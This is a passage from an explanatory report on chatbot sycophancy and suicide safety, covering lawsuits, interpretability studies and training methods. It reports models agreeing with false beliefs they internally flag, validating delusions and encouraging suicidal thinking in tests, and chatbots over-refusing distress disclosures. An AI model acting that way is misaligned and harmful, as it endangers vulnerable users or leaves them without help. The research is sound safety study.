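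The states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026). OpenAI's public statements may therefore matter more in these cases than in *Raine*. A published rule that ChatGPT must not enable self-harm could look like a promise to consumers. OpenAI can point to its repeated warnings that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It is uncertain how a court would treat either argument.

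In its reply to the states, OpenAI pointed to its age-specific protections, including parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. The company also argued for industry-wide policies instead of ones for a single company. Newsroom America reports that Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. By comparison, 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

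### Refusing or staying in the conversation

The Raine family's complaint asks the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods, which goes further than a return to stock refusals. There is a serious argument for this. Reducing access to lethal means is one of the better-established steps in suicide prevention, and an automatic cutoff doesn't depend on the model's judgment in a crisis. Outsiders can also easily check whether a company has followed such a rule.

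Many clinicians would object to ending the conversation. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else, and some people with no diagnosis or treatment use chatbots as their main or only mental health support. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that leaving them with only a phone number may amount to abandonment, and none of the adults Crisis Text Line interviewed reported using such a number. An automatic stop would also miss people who never mention suicide, because a filter for openly dangerous requests would have nothing to detect.

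Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues named their study *The Goldilocks Zone* after the balance developers must find between risk to the user and risk to the institution. A chatbot that answers too freely can harm the user and expose the company to a lawsuit, while one that avoids the subject protects the company but may leave the user without help. The chatbots they tested in 2024 tended to err towards avoiding the subject.

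Lawsuits may push developers further toward refusal. A family can take the transcript of a harmful reply to court. If a person closes the app after a refusal and gets worse, the transcript shows only a cautious reply, and it is very hard to prove that a better one would have helped. A company that sets its rules mainly to avoid liability will therefore tend to have its models refuse more than clinicians would advise, even if its lawyers and engineers all want to prevent deaths.

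Keeping a suicidal person talking to the chatbot is also risky, because training may have made the chatbot agreeable. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the rest. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real replies are not independent, so this only illustrates how a small error rate adds up. A rule against ending the conversation leads to more replies and so more chances for error, and a company that profits from longer conversations has little incentive to notice the errors. OpenAI has committed not to optimise for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users, but its staff's accounts of how it chose the April 2025 update give some reason to want outside checks on that commitment.

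A chatbot can refuse to give information about means of suicide and still talk about what has happened, whether the person is safe tonight and whom they could call, which resolves much of this dispute. Clinicians recommend roughly this combination, and OpenAI has asked for it in its rules since at least February 2025. Developers have since tried to train models more directly to do this, with methods such as safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful reply that stays within safety limits.

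The family and OpenAI could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether to end the conversation, because the answer depends on how reliably a model can do both. Let s be the chance that a chatbot which keeps talking eventually gives a harmful reply, H the harm that such a reply does, and A the harm of ending the conversation. Ending it is the safer policy when

s × H > A

Tests give some idea of s, which varies widely between models and even between versions of the same one. Ending the conversation could therefore have been the better rule for one version of ChatGPT but not for the next. A is much harder to measure because the person has left the conversation. A company that ends the conversation could reduce A by connecting the person directly to a trained human, if one is available and the person agrees, instead of just giving them a phone number.

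Adults' right to make their own decisions complicates the choice further. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI aimed to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and kept most rules overridable to avoid being paternalistic. Adults have many legitimate reasons to discuss suicide, such as losing someone, writing a novel, or wanting to talk about old suicidal thoughts without triggering a crisis response. If a chatbot treats all of these people as emergencies, some will learn to hide what they feel, which makes those at real risk harder to recognise.

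The autonomy argument is much weaker when someone in a crisis asks for information about suicide methods. The wish to die often comes and goes. A person who gets no answer can still reconsider later, but death removes that chance. The reasoning behind OpenAI's own example of an email that the user might regret sending therefore applies much more strongly here. This is why OpenAI can consistently let adults override its defaults on tone and advice while allowing nobody to override its ban on enabling self-harm.

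A chatbot that never refuses a request can also fail to respect someone's autonomy, for example if it keeps validating their hopelessness or encourages them to rely on it instead of their friends. In the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their own side of a conflict, yet they trusted it more. People who keep returning to such a chatbot may get very little help making good choices, even if they feel free to choose.

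## Why a model that recognises danger can still give way

A rule about suicide helps only if the model recognises that the rule applies and changes its reply accordingly. A model can therefore give a harmful reply either because it missed the risk or because it recognised the risk and complied anyway. Better detection, perhaps from training examples with subtler cues, helps in the first case but does little in the second.

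A model's replies alone seldom show whether it missed the danger or recognised it and gave way. In *Between Help and Harm*, models could label a crisis when asked to, yet sometimes answered such messages as ordinary questions. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. The model could have missed the hints, or picked them up and still treated the literal request as its task.

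### Reading and changing a model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate whether the text has some property, such as being false. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its replies change:

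h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way. Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations for examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average for examples that don't.

In this research, saying that a model "recognises" an error or a danger means only that its activations carry a usable signal of it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. Successful steering shows that changing the activations along a direction can change replies, but other factors may determine them in ordinary use.

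### When the user is wrong about a fact

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models can register an error and still agree. Pandey examined twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and ranked each model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Pandey also ranked the heads, using different questions, by how differently they responded when a user suggested a right answer and when a user suggested a wrong one. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings.

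When Pandey silenced the shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B, its agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So the heads seem to help the model act on its recognition of an error when a user presses it, while its knowledge of the facts remains elsewhere in the model. Silencing the heads did not have this effect in the largest models, where more components share this function. But removing the corresponding direction from Llama 3.3 70B's activations still raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points.

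Meta built Llama 3.3 70B from the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 70B but updated the training that followed. The newer version was about a tenth as sycophantic, but it still had the shared heads. The updated training apparently affected what the model does with the error signal more than whether it has one.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' preferences from layer to layer. The researchers gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice questions, with and without a wrong opinion from the user. When the opinion was included, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Three of the seven had never been instruction-tuned, so this kind of agreement does not require assistant training.

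For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang's team estimated which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. They put the four options' scores, l, on a scale from 0 to 1:

decision score of x = (lₓ − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)

When the user gave no opinion, the model began to prefer the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. If the user suggested a wrong answer, the model came to favour it at about the same depth and never strongly preferred the correct one. "Overridden" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model does not settle on the right answer and then drop it.

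Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting activations from a run without the opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. This is weaker causal evidence than it sounds, because they swapped activations at the last layer, layer 32, where doing so is almost the same as swapping the answers.

The two accounts are compatible because a model can carry a signal that the user's claim is false without using it to favour the true answer. Pandey presents the newer results as an extension of Wang's. Small changes in wording also matter. Opinions in the first person ("I believe") produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than the same opinions attributed to someone else, while a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Yao and colleagues found that models followed a professor more than a stranger, but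 their prompts drew a much starker contrast by describing the stranger as usually wrong.

### Agreement and praise are separate

All of these results concern questions with a known answer. Most of what a distressed person says about their own life can't be checked against one, so it matters whether different kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Praise had a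 largely separate direction throughout.

The researchers then steered one behaviour at a time. In the table, the first number is the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, and the second is the largest change in either of the other two.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
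| Agreeing with true claims | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praising the user | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

A developer could therefore stop a chatbot from flattering users without changing how readily it agrees with them. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test emotional validation or acceptance of the user's framing, which matter more in a conversation about despair. Their results are a reason to measure those behaviours separately, but don't show how those behaviours relate to false agreement.

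In five models, Pandey found that agreement on contested questions used many of the same attention heads as agreement on facts but wrote an almost unrelated direction into the activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual and opinion sycophancy are more unified in Gemma 3 and more distinct in Llama 3.1. A probe trained on false trivia might therefore detect agreement with a user's bleak view of themselves in one model but miss it in another.

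### From training data to a sycophancy direction

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for character traits, including sycophancy, from descriptions of those traits. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), Chen's team showed that these directions can reveal when further training has shifted a model's character, often in ways its developers did not expect. The team also proposed steering during training to prevent unwanted shifts.

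Yang and colleagues used the same general idea to score the training data of three open models. They took 450 questions in which a user gives a short biography and an opinion, and paired each question with an agreeing and a disagreeing answer. The two answers differed only in one letter, A or B, so differences in style could not explain the resulting direction. They checked that steering along this direction could make the model more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it.

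The direction came from opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. A reply that gently accepts someone's hopelessness might score low on it, so developers who used it to filter their data could leave such replies in.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions made for playing a role can steer a model away from agreeing with the user about as well as a direction built to target sycophancy. This suggests that sycophancy depends partly on which character the model is writing, and this becomes important when the user is upset.

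### Emotion and the pull towards agreement

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's commercial chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. These directions represent concepts of emotions, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

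The "loving" direction was active just before Claude replied to a wide range of emotional messages, from good news to an eviction notice. In tests where users described unlikely beliefs, such as receiving messages from a dead grandfather, it was most active where Claude affirmed the user and less active where Claude pushed back. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

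One test user was frightened because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely offered other explanations and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. Steering it slightly towards "loving" led it to reinforce the delusion, while steering it away made it blunter. When the researchers steered it away from "calm", it became erratic and alarming, and insisted on immediate psychiatric care.

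This is some of the best evidence from model internals on emotional conversations, and it fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models for warmth makes them less accurate. It doesn't show that warmth and honesty are incompatible, because steering a concept also affects everything linked to it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to push back honestly and warmly.

Anthropic's post-training had already made Claude somewhat less eager to agree. When a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them, the base model mixed gratitude with concern, while the post-trained model stated its concern more directly. But the internal shift towards more reflective and subdued emotions was about the same for neutral questions as for difficult ones. The training seems to have changed Claude's general tone more than it taught a specific response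 to vulnerable users.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering other models towards lower emotional arousal reduced sycophancy on opinion questions, in one set from 97% to 84%. In Claude, however, steering towards "calm", a low-arousal emotion, raised sycophancy. The models and tests differ, and answers to multiple-choice opinion questions may not be a good guide to how a model behaves in a conversation about someone's fears.

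### Drifting out of the assistant's role

Lu and colleagues looked for a single direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for those roles from the average for the usual assistant. Then they ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and measured where each reply fell along this direction.

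The models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations. Messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that caused the most drift. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, replies further from the assistant character tended to precede more harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), although many other characters were harmless.

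In one case study, Qwen presented itself as a permanent companion to a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thinking. The researchers replayed both conversations with the same user messages, but stopped the models' activations from moving too far from the assistant's usual range. This time Qwen encouraged contact with others, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress.

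The users' words were identical in the replay, so the text contained enough for Llama to identify the danger. Llama might also have registered it in the original run, but nobody probed for that. These are two simulated conversations, and a replay cannot show how a person would have responded to the better replies. They suggest a possibility between missing a risk and overriding it, in which the character the model is playing affects whether the risk influences the reply.

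### When people disclose suicidal thoughts

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations on disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight models social media posts from three collections, two with around 1,500 posts each. In some runs, they added labels for what the post expressed, such as feeling like a burden. In others, they added a protocol that clinicians had helped write, with instructions on acknowledging the disclosure, checking immediate safety and connecting the person to support.

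At least part of the problem was that the models lacked a suitable way to respond. The labels should have fixed the problem if it were only a failure to recognise the disclosure. They made the models engage more, but did not reliably make the replies less risky and sometimes made them riskier. The clinicians' protocol consistently reduced both risk and refusals.

Another language model, GPT-5 nano, checked the replies for 29 possible faults and counted a reply as risky if it had even one. By that strict standard, between 17.8% and 63.9% of the unaided replies to posts from a Reddit support forum were risky, depending on the model. The most common problem was not paying attention to what the person had disclosed. The Reddit users were also writing to other people, not to a chatbot.

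Refusal was a smaller problem, concentrated in a few models. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts. Goel and colleagues derived a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and found that it helped predict which disclosures a model would refuse. Such a model may be treating a plea for help much like a request for something dangerous. Suppressing the direction made models engage more, but in several cases their replies became riskier. The researchers also cite evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent danger without responding to it as it should.

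### Why long conversations are harder

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. In the notation for language models, the reply at turn t comes from

π(yₜ | s, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … , xₜ)

where s is the system prompt, the x's are the user's messages and the y's are the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the student who failed the exam has already received ten sympathetic replies that accept everything they say, those replies are part of the text the model continues, and an eleventh in the same vein becomes more likely. That is an inference from how prediction works. Lu and colleagues cite related evidence that models drift from a character set by a system prompt within a few turns, because they pay less attention to the prompt as the conversation grows. System prompts are also where some companies put guidance on sensitive subjects.

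The same context can reveal danger. A request to draft a text message to friends looks harmless until the model connects it with earlier remarks about sleepless nights and being a burden. Suppose 1% of users are at serious risk, and each of five small signs is three times as common among them as among everyone else. One sign raises the probability of serious risk from 1% to about 3%. If the signs are independent, all five raise the odds to (1/99) × 3⁵, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71%. A system that judges each message alone would estimate the risk at about 3% each time and never react.

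The public datasets used to train open models consist largely of single questions and short exchanges, and raters who compare two replies rarely read weeks of conversation first. A model can therefore learn to refuse a dangerous request in a first message without learning to refuse it after a hundred friendly messages.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules much later in the conversation. The model's parameters stay the same during a chat, but the input changes and moves further from the examples used to train the model to be careful.

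In that example, the model first responds to the danger but later gives way. The same statement also says that the classifiers that should block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how severe the content was, and that ChatGPT might miss the danger when a user who had gone two nights without sleep cheerfully claimed to be invincible.

### OpenAI's gains in May 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs into later conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. This narrow scope matters because general memory can make sycophancy worse, as OpenAI had seen before the April 2025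 update.

In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the figures are relative increases, the starting rates were at most 67% and 72%, because the new rates cannot exceed 100%. At least 33% of the tests within long conversations and 28% of those across separate conversations would then have lacked a safe response before the change.

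The percentages also do not show how long the conversations were, how many OpenAI tested or how dangerous the remaining failures were. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT fails real users. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but it did not report how often a summary made ChatGPT needlessly wary of, say, a grieving user. Anthropic has published more informative figures for its own test. Peart and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Opus 4.5 in 86%.

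### Independent tests over many turns

The clearest independent test separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of how the warning signs arrive. Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with ingredients at hand. With three experienced mental health support workers, they added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of which was a crisis on its own. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other spread them over the conversation. The support workers decided what a good reply would do in each of nine scenarios, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task.

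Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard 26% to 59% of the time when the signs appeared together, and 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Conversation length cannot explain the gap, because both versions had the same number of turns. The replies don't show whether the models failed to combine the signs or combined them and carried on with the task.

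The two Claude models did much better. With the signs spread out, Claude Opus 5 met the standard 87% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 59%. Language models therefore don't inevitably miss gradual disclosures. The test provides less evidence about suicide itself, because its scenarios deliberately stopped short of a crisis, and it relies on the judgement of three people. In another study, three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies agreed poorly, partly because some prioritised safety and others engagement.

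Noticing a pattern is hard for professionals too. Of 1,538 people in the UK who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

In an experiment on suicide that Peart and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues sent three assistants the same user messages in three ways. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when the messages came one at a time with no shared context, 87.5% when they were merged into a single prompt, and 50.0% when they were spread over five turns of conversation. In 15-turn simulations with culturally specific hints of suicide risk, GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

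Longer conversations can also help a model recognise risk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the odds of a model acknowledging risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns as users disclosed more. At the first turn, models acknowledged the risk in 85% of messages about past self-harm but only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. Repeated warning signs give a model more evidence of risk, but they may not help if they are scattered among requests about recipes and emails.

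However, a model that acknowledges the risk can still give unsafe replies later. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four chatbots the same opening disclosure from a simulated teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. By turn 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro had described a suicidal wish as something gentler and offered distractions without any referral. At turn 20, Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines and validated the suicidal thoughts in the same reply. The crisis lines are good evidence that Grok had recognised the danger but failed to respond safely. These examples come from single conversations, and even the two models that began well had rates of what the study calls "high-intensity harm" of 8–12% (Claude) and 10–23% (GPT-5.5).

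### What real chat logs add

Simulated users follow a script or another model's idea of a person in distress. Real users also change in response to the chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of delusions associated with AI, reports an analysis of 1,319 conversations in which GPT-4o adapted to the user's style mostly after the first message, while users moved gradually towards the chatbot's style.

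In March 2026, Moore and colleagues released the largest study of such delusions in real logs, covering 19 users and 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. It averages about 20,600 messages per user and 82 per conversation, far more than any of the tests above. Augustin and colleagues report that more than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. Conversations tended to continue when the chatbot expressed romantic interest or endorsed the user's delusions.

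The 70% applies only to these users, who do not represent chatbot users generally. Longer conversations may lead to more endorsement, or people deep in a delusion may both write more and invite more endorsement. The logs also concern delusions, which only partly resemble suicidal despair, though in both a belief can harden when nobody questions it.

Augustin and colleagues propose that three tendencies reinforce one another over time: the chatbot mirrors the user's language, builds content around their personal history and validates what they say. They present this "amplification spiral" as a hypothesis that still needs testing. *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, gives it some support. Where Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it did so mainly through sycophantic validation, followed by precise claims about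 things nobody could know. Users built on the beliefs Claude had validated and came back for more validation, but rarely asked it to check whether those beliefs were true.

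## Training changes that reduce the tendency, and their costs

A spiral of validation forms one reply at a time, and developers have several ways to train a model to reply differently. The most direct is to ask clinicians what a good reply looks like and train the model to reply that way.

### Clinicians' standards in the October 2025 GPT-5 update

OpenAI took this approach with the version of GPT-5 that became ChatGPT's default on 3 October 2025. Staff mapped the kinds of harm they wanted to prevent, then wrote guides ("taxonomies") describing sensitive conversations and ideal and undesired replies, which outside experts reviewed. More than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300 who have practised in 60 countries, wrote ideal replies, analysed the chatbot's replies or rated them for safety. OpenAI then used the same standard to train the model and to measure the result.

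The company tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and an automated grader checked whether the replies followed the taxonomies.

| Test conversations | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% |

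These scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update to GPT-5's safety report, the company built such tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. This makes the tests useful for finding remaining problems, but it also exaggerates progress. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts. If a test contained only the first model's failures, that model would score 0% and the other would score 90%.

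Clinicians also found an improvement, though they compared the new version with the older GPT-4o. The new version gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer about other serious mental health problems. OpenAI estimates that, in live use, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standard 65% less often. That estimate depends on the company's own detection of rare conversations but doesn't have the same selection problem.

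OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. How much better that is than chance depends on how many replies they approved. If each clinician approved half of them at random, two would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, two would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly any better. So a compliance score of 97% means that the replies nearly always met OpenAI's standard, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of them.

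The addendum also reports two older self-harm tests, which check only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI prohibits. After the update, the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on prompts about the intent to self-harm and from 80.5% to 89% on the hardest requests for instructions, where about one in nine replies still broke the rules.

The update may have made the model slightly less accurate. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI does not explain the decline. The decline is consistent with Ibrahim's finding that training for warmth makes models less accurate, but other changes between the two versions could also have caused it.

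Later models did not reliably keep the gains. In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave direct responses to more than twice as many of the high-risk RAND questions as its predecessor, GPT-5. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a set of hard, long conversations, but it worked on the problem again in May 2026, using safety summaries.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

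Before GPT-5, OpenAI mostly trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why this is fragile. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics. Both asked for the same information, but o3 refused the one that sounded more like a request for help with wrongdoing and fully answered the other. In the RAND tests, models had a similar weakness with questions about suicide. They refused requests for instructions but often supplied an equally risky fact.

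Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the reply instead of the request. Researchers first create example replies by giving a reasoning model a request and the written policy for that kind of request, telling it to consult the policy, and recording its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train the chatbot on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. The chatbot learns to answer fully if the request is harmless, give general guidance if some of the content is restricted, and politely refuse and offer alternatives if it cannot safely help even in part.

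In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores each reply's safety (s) from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness (h). The chatbot's reward is the product:

r = h × s

A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing the task or by supporting the user's well-being and underlying goals in another way, such as offering safe alternatives. The invented scores below illustrate this for a request for dangerous information.

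| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and ends the conversation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Withholds the information and keeps talking | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Keeps talking but gives away a minor detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Gives all the information | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a scoring guide adds up points, a reply's points for being supportive can offset the points it loses for being dangerous. Multiplying the scores prevents this in the worst case, because a reply with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, but it still allows smaller trade-offs. In the table, the reply that reveals a minor detail scores slightly higher than the one that withholds everything, so a developer would need to penalise even small leaks heavily on a subject like suicide.

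Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions gave safer replies to ambiguous requests and was about as safe as the other version on requests that were clearly harmless or clearly malicious. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered cautions and alternatives instead of only refusing.

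Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained ones, and rated a third fewer of the safe-completion replies clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply more helpful 30% of the time. The one setback was a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit acts. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, and a reward that tolerates minor lapses would tend to produce failures of that kind.

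This is strong evidence for the method in general, but the main tests covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and private information, not suicide. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour also tells the model to disengage when a user clearly intends harm, even if the user asks only for general information. If the model applied that rule to someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts, it would end a conversation that clinicians want to continue. Safe-completion training therefore needs a separate policy for suicide, such as the one in the Model Spec.

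The method would also do little for the student who wants to drop their friends. Drafting a text that says the student is busy until summer violates no safety policy, so it would get a full safety score and a high score for doing the task. A reply that asks about the shame might earn points for supporting the student's well-being, depending on how much the helpfulness model rewards that compared with doing the task. In the paper's tests, the grader gave the top mark of 4 for fully addressing the request and only 2 for general well-being guidance. The training reduces how often models fulfil dangerous requests more than it reduces their general habit of taking requests literally.

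### Written principles in place of raters

If raters like agreement too much, a developer can instead have a language model score replies against written principles. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI and calls the set of principles a constitution. The score depends on the principles and on how the grading model interprets them. Raters' tastes can still affect the score indirectly, because developers usually train the grading model on human preferences too.

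Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how it used this method to reduce sycophancy. The company used an automated classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

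Users objected to Claude's view in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with objections and 9% of those without. Anthropic therefore collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create invented relationship conversations. For each conversation, Claude wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.

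Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. In one test, a user asked whether their texts to someone were clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 maintained that the texts were not clingy, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier. Its reply was accurate and used context that the question left out, and a person at risk would need the same from a model.

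Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. In the test, the models continued real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, so the results have the same selection problem as OpenAI's tests. Copies of Claude also graded both the training replies and the results, so training could leave in place a kind of sycophancy that Claude fails to recognise, and the score would not reflect it.

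### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

A written standard can describe what a good reply contains or list what a reply must not contain. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that models learn prohibitions more reliably than descriptions of good replies. (Quan Cheng is not the Cheng who led the research on social sycophancy.) What makes one reply better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and how accuracy, tone and detail fit together. A choice between two replies records only which one was preferred, so the model learns whatever simple features preferred replies tend to share, such as agreement.

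In this view, errors are easier to specify. A reviewer can usually check whether a reply contains a false statement without knowing everything else about the user. Each added prohibition rules out more bad replies without readmitting any already excluded, whereas two preferences can conflict. Quan Cheng cites experiments in which models trained only by penalising wrong reasoning did as well on mathematics problems as models trained with standard reinforcement learning.

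The paper contains no new experiments, and the existing evidence on sycophancy is weaker than the paper suggests. Quan Cheng cites Sharma's 2023 study for the claim that Claude, with its constitutional training, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of the questions in that study. The paper also lists Kahneman-Tversky Optimization among the successful methods because it gives extra weight to bad replies. Williams and colleagues, however, used the same method to train models to manipulate vulnerable users. Penalising bad replies helps only if the people or models rating them recognise the harm.

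The argument applies to only some of the failures in conversations about suicide. The models in the RAND tests almost never answered requests for instructions, so they seem to have learned a clear prohibition well. The harder questions asked for facts that are harmless in a lecture but dangerous in a crisis, so a rule against answering them has to take context into account. Prohibitions also can't produce a good conversation, because a blank refusal breaks none of them. Quan Cheng accepts this limit and suggests keeping preferences for qualities such as helpfulness and tone. For a suicidal user, that would mean combining a firm ban on information about means of suicide with clinicians' examples of how to stay engaged with the person.

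### Teaching the reasons for a rule

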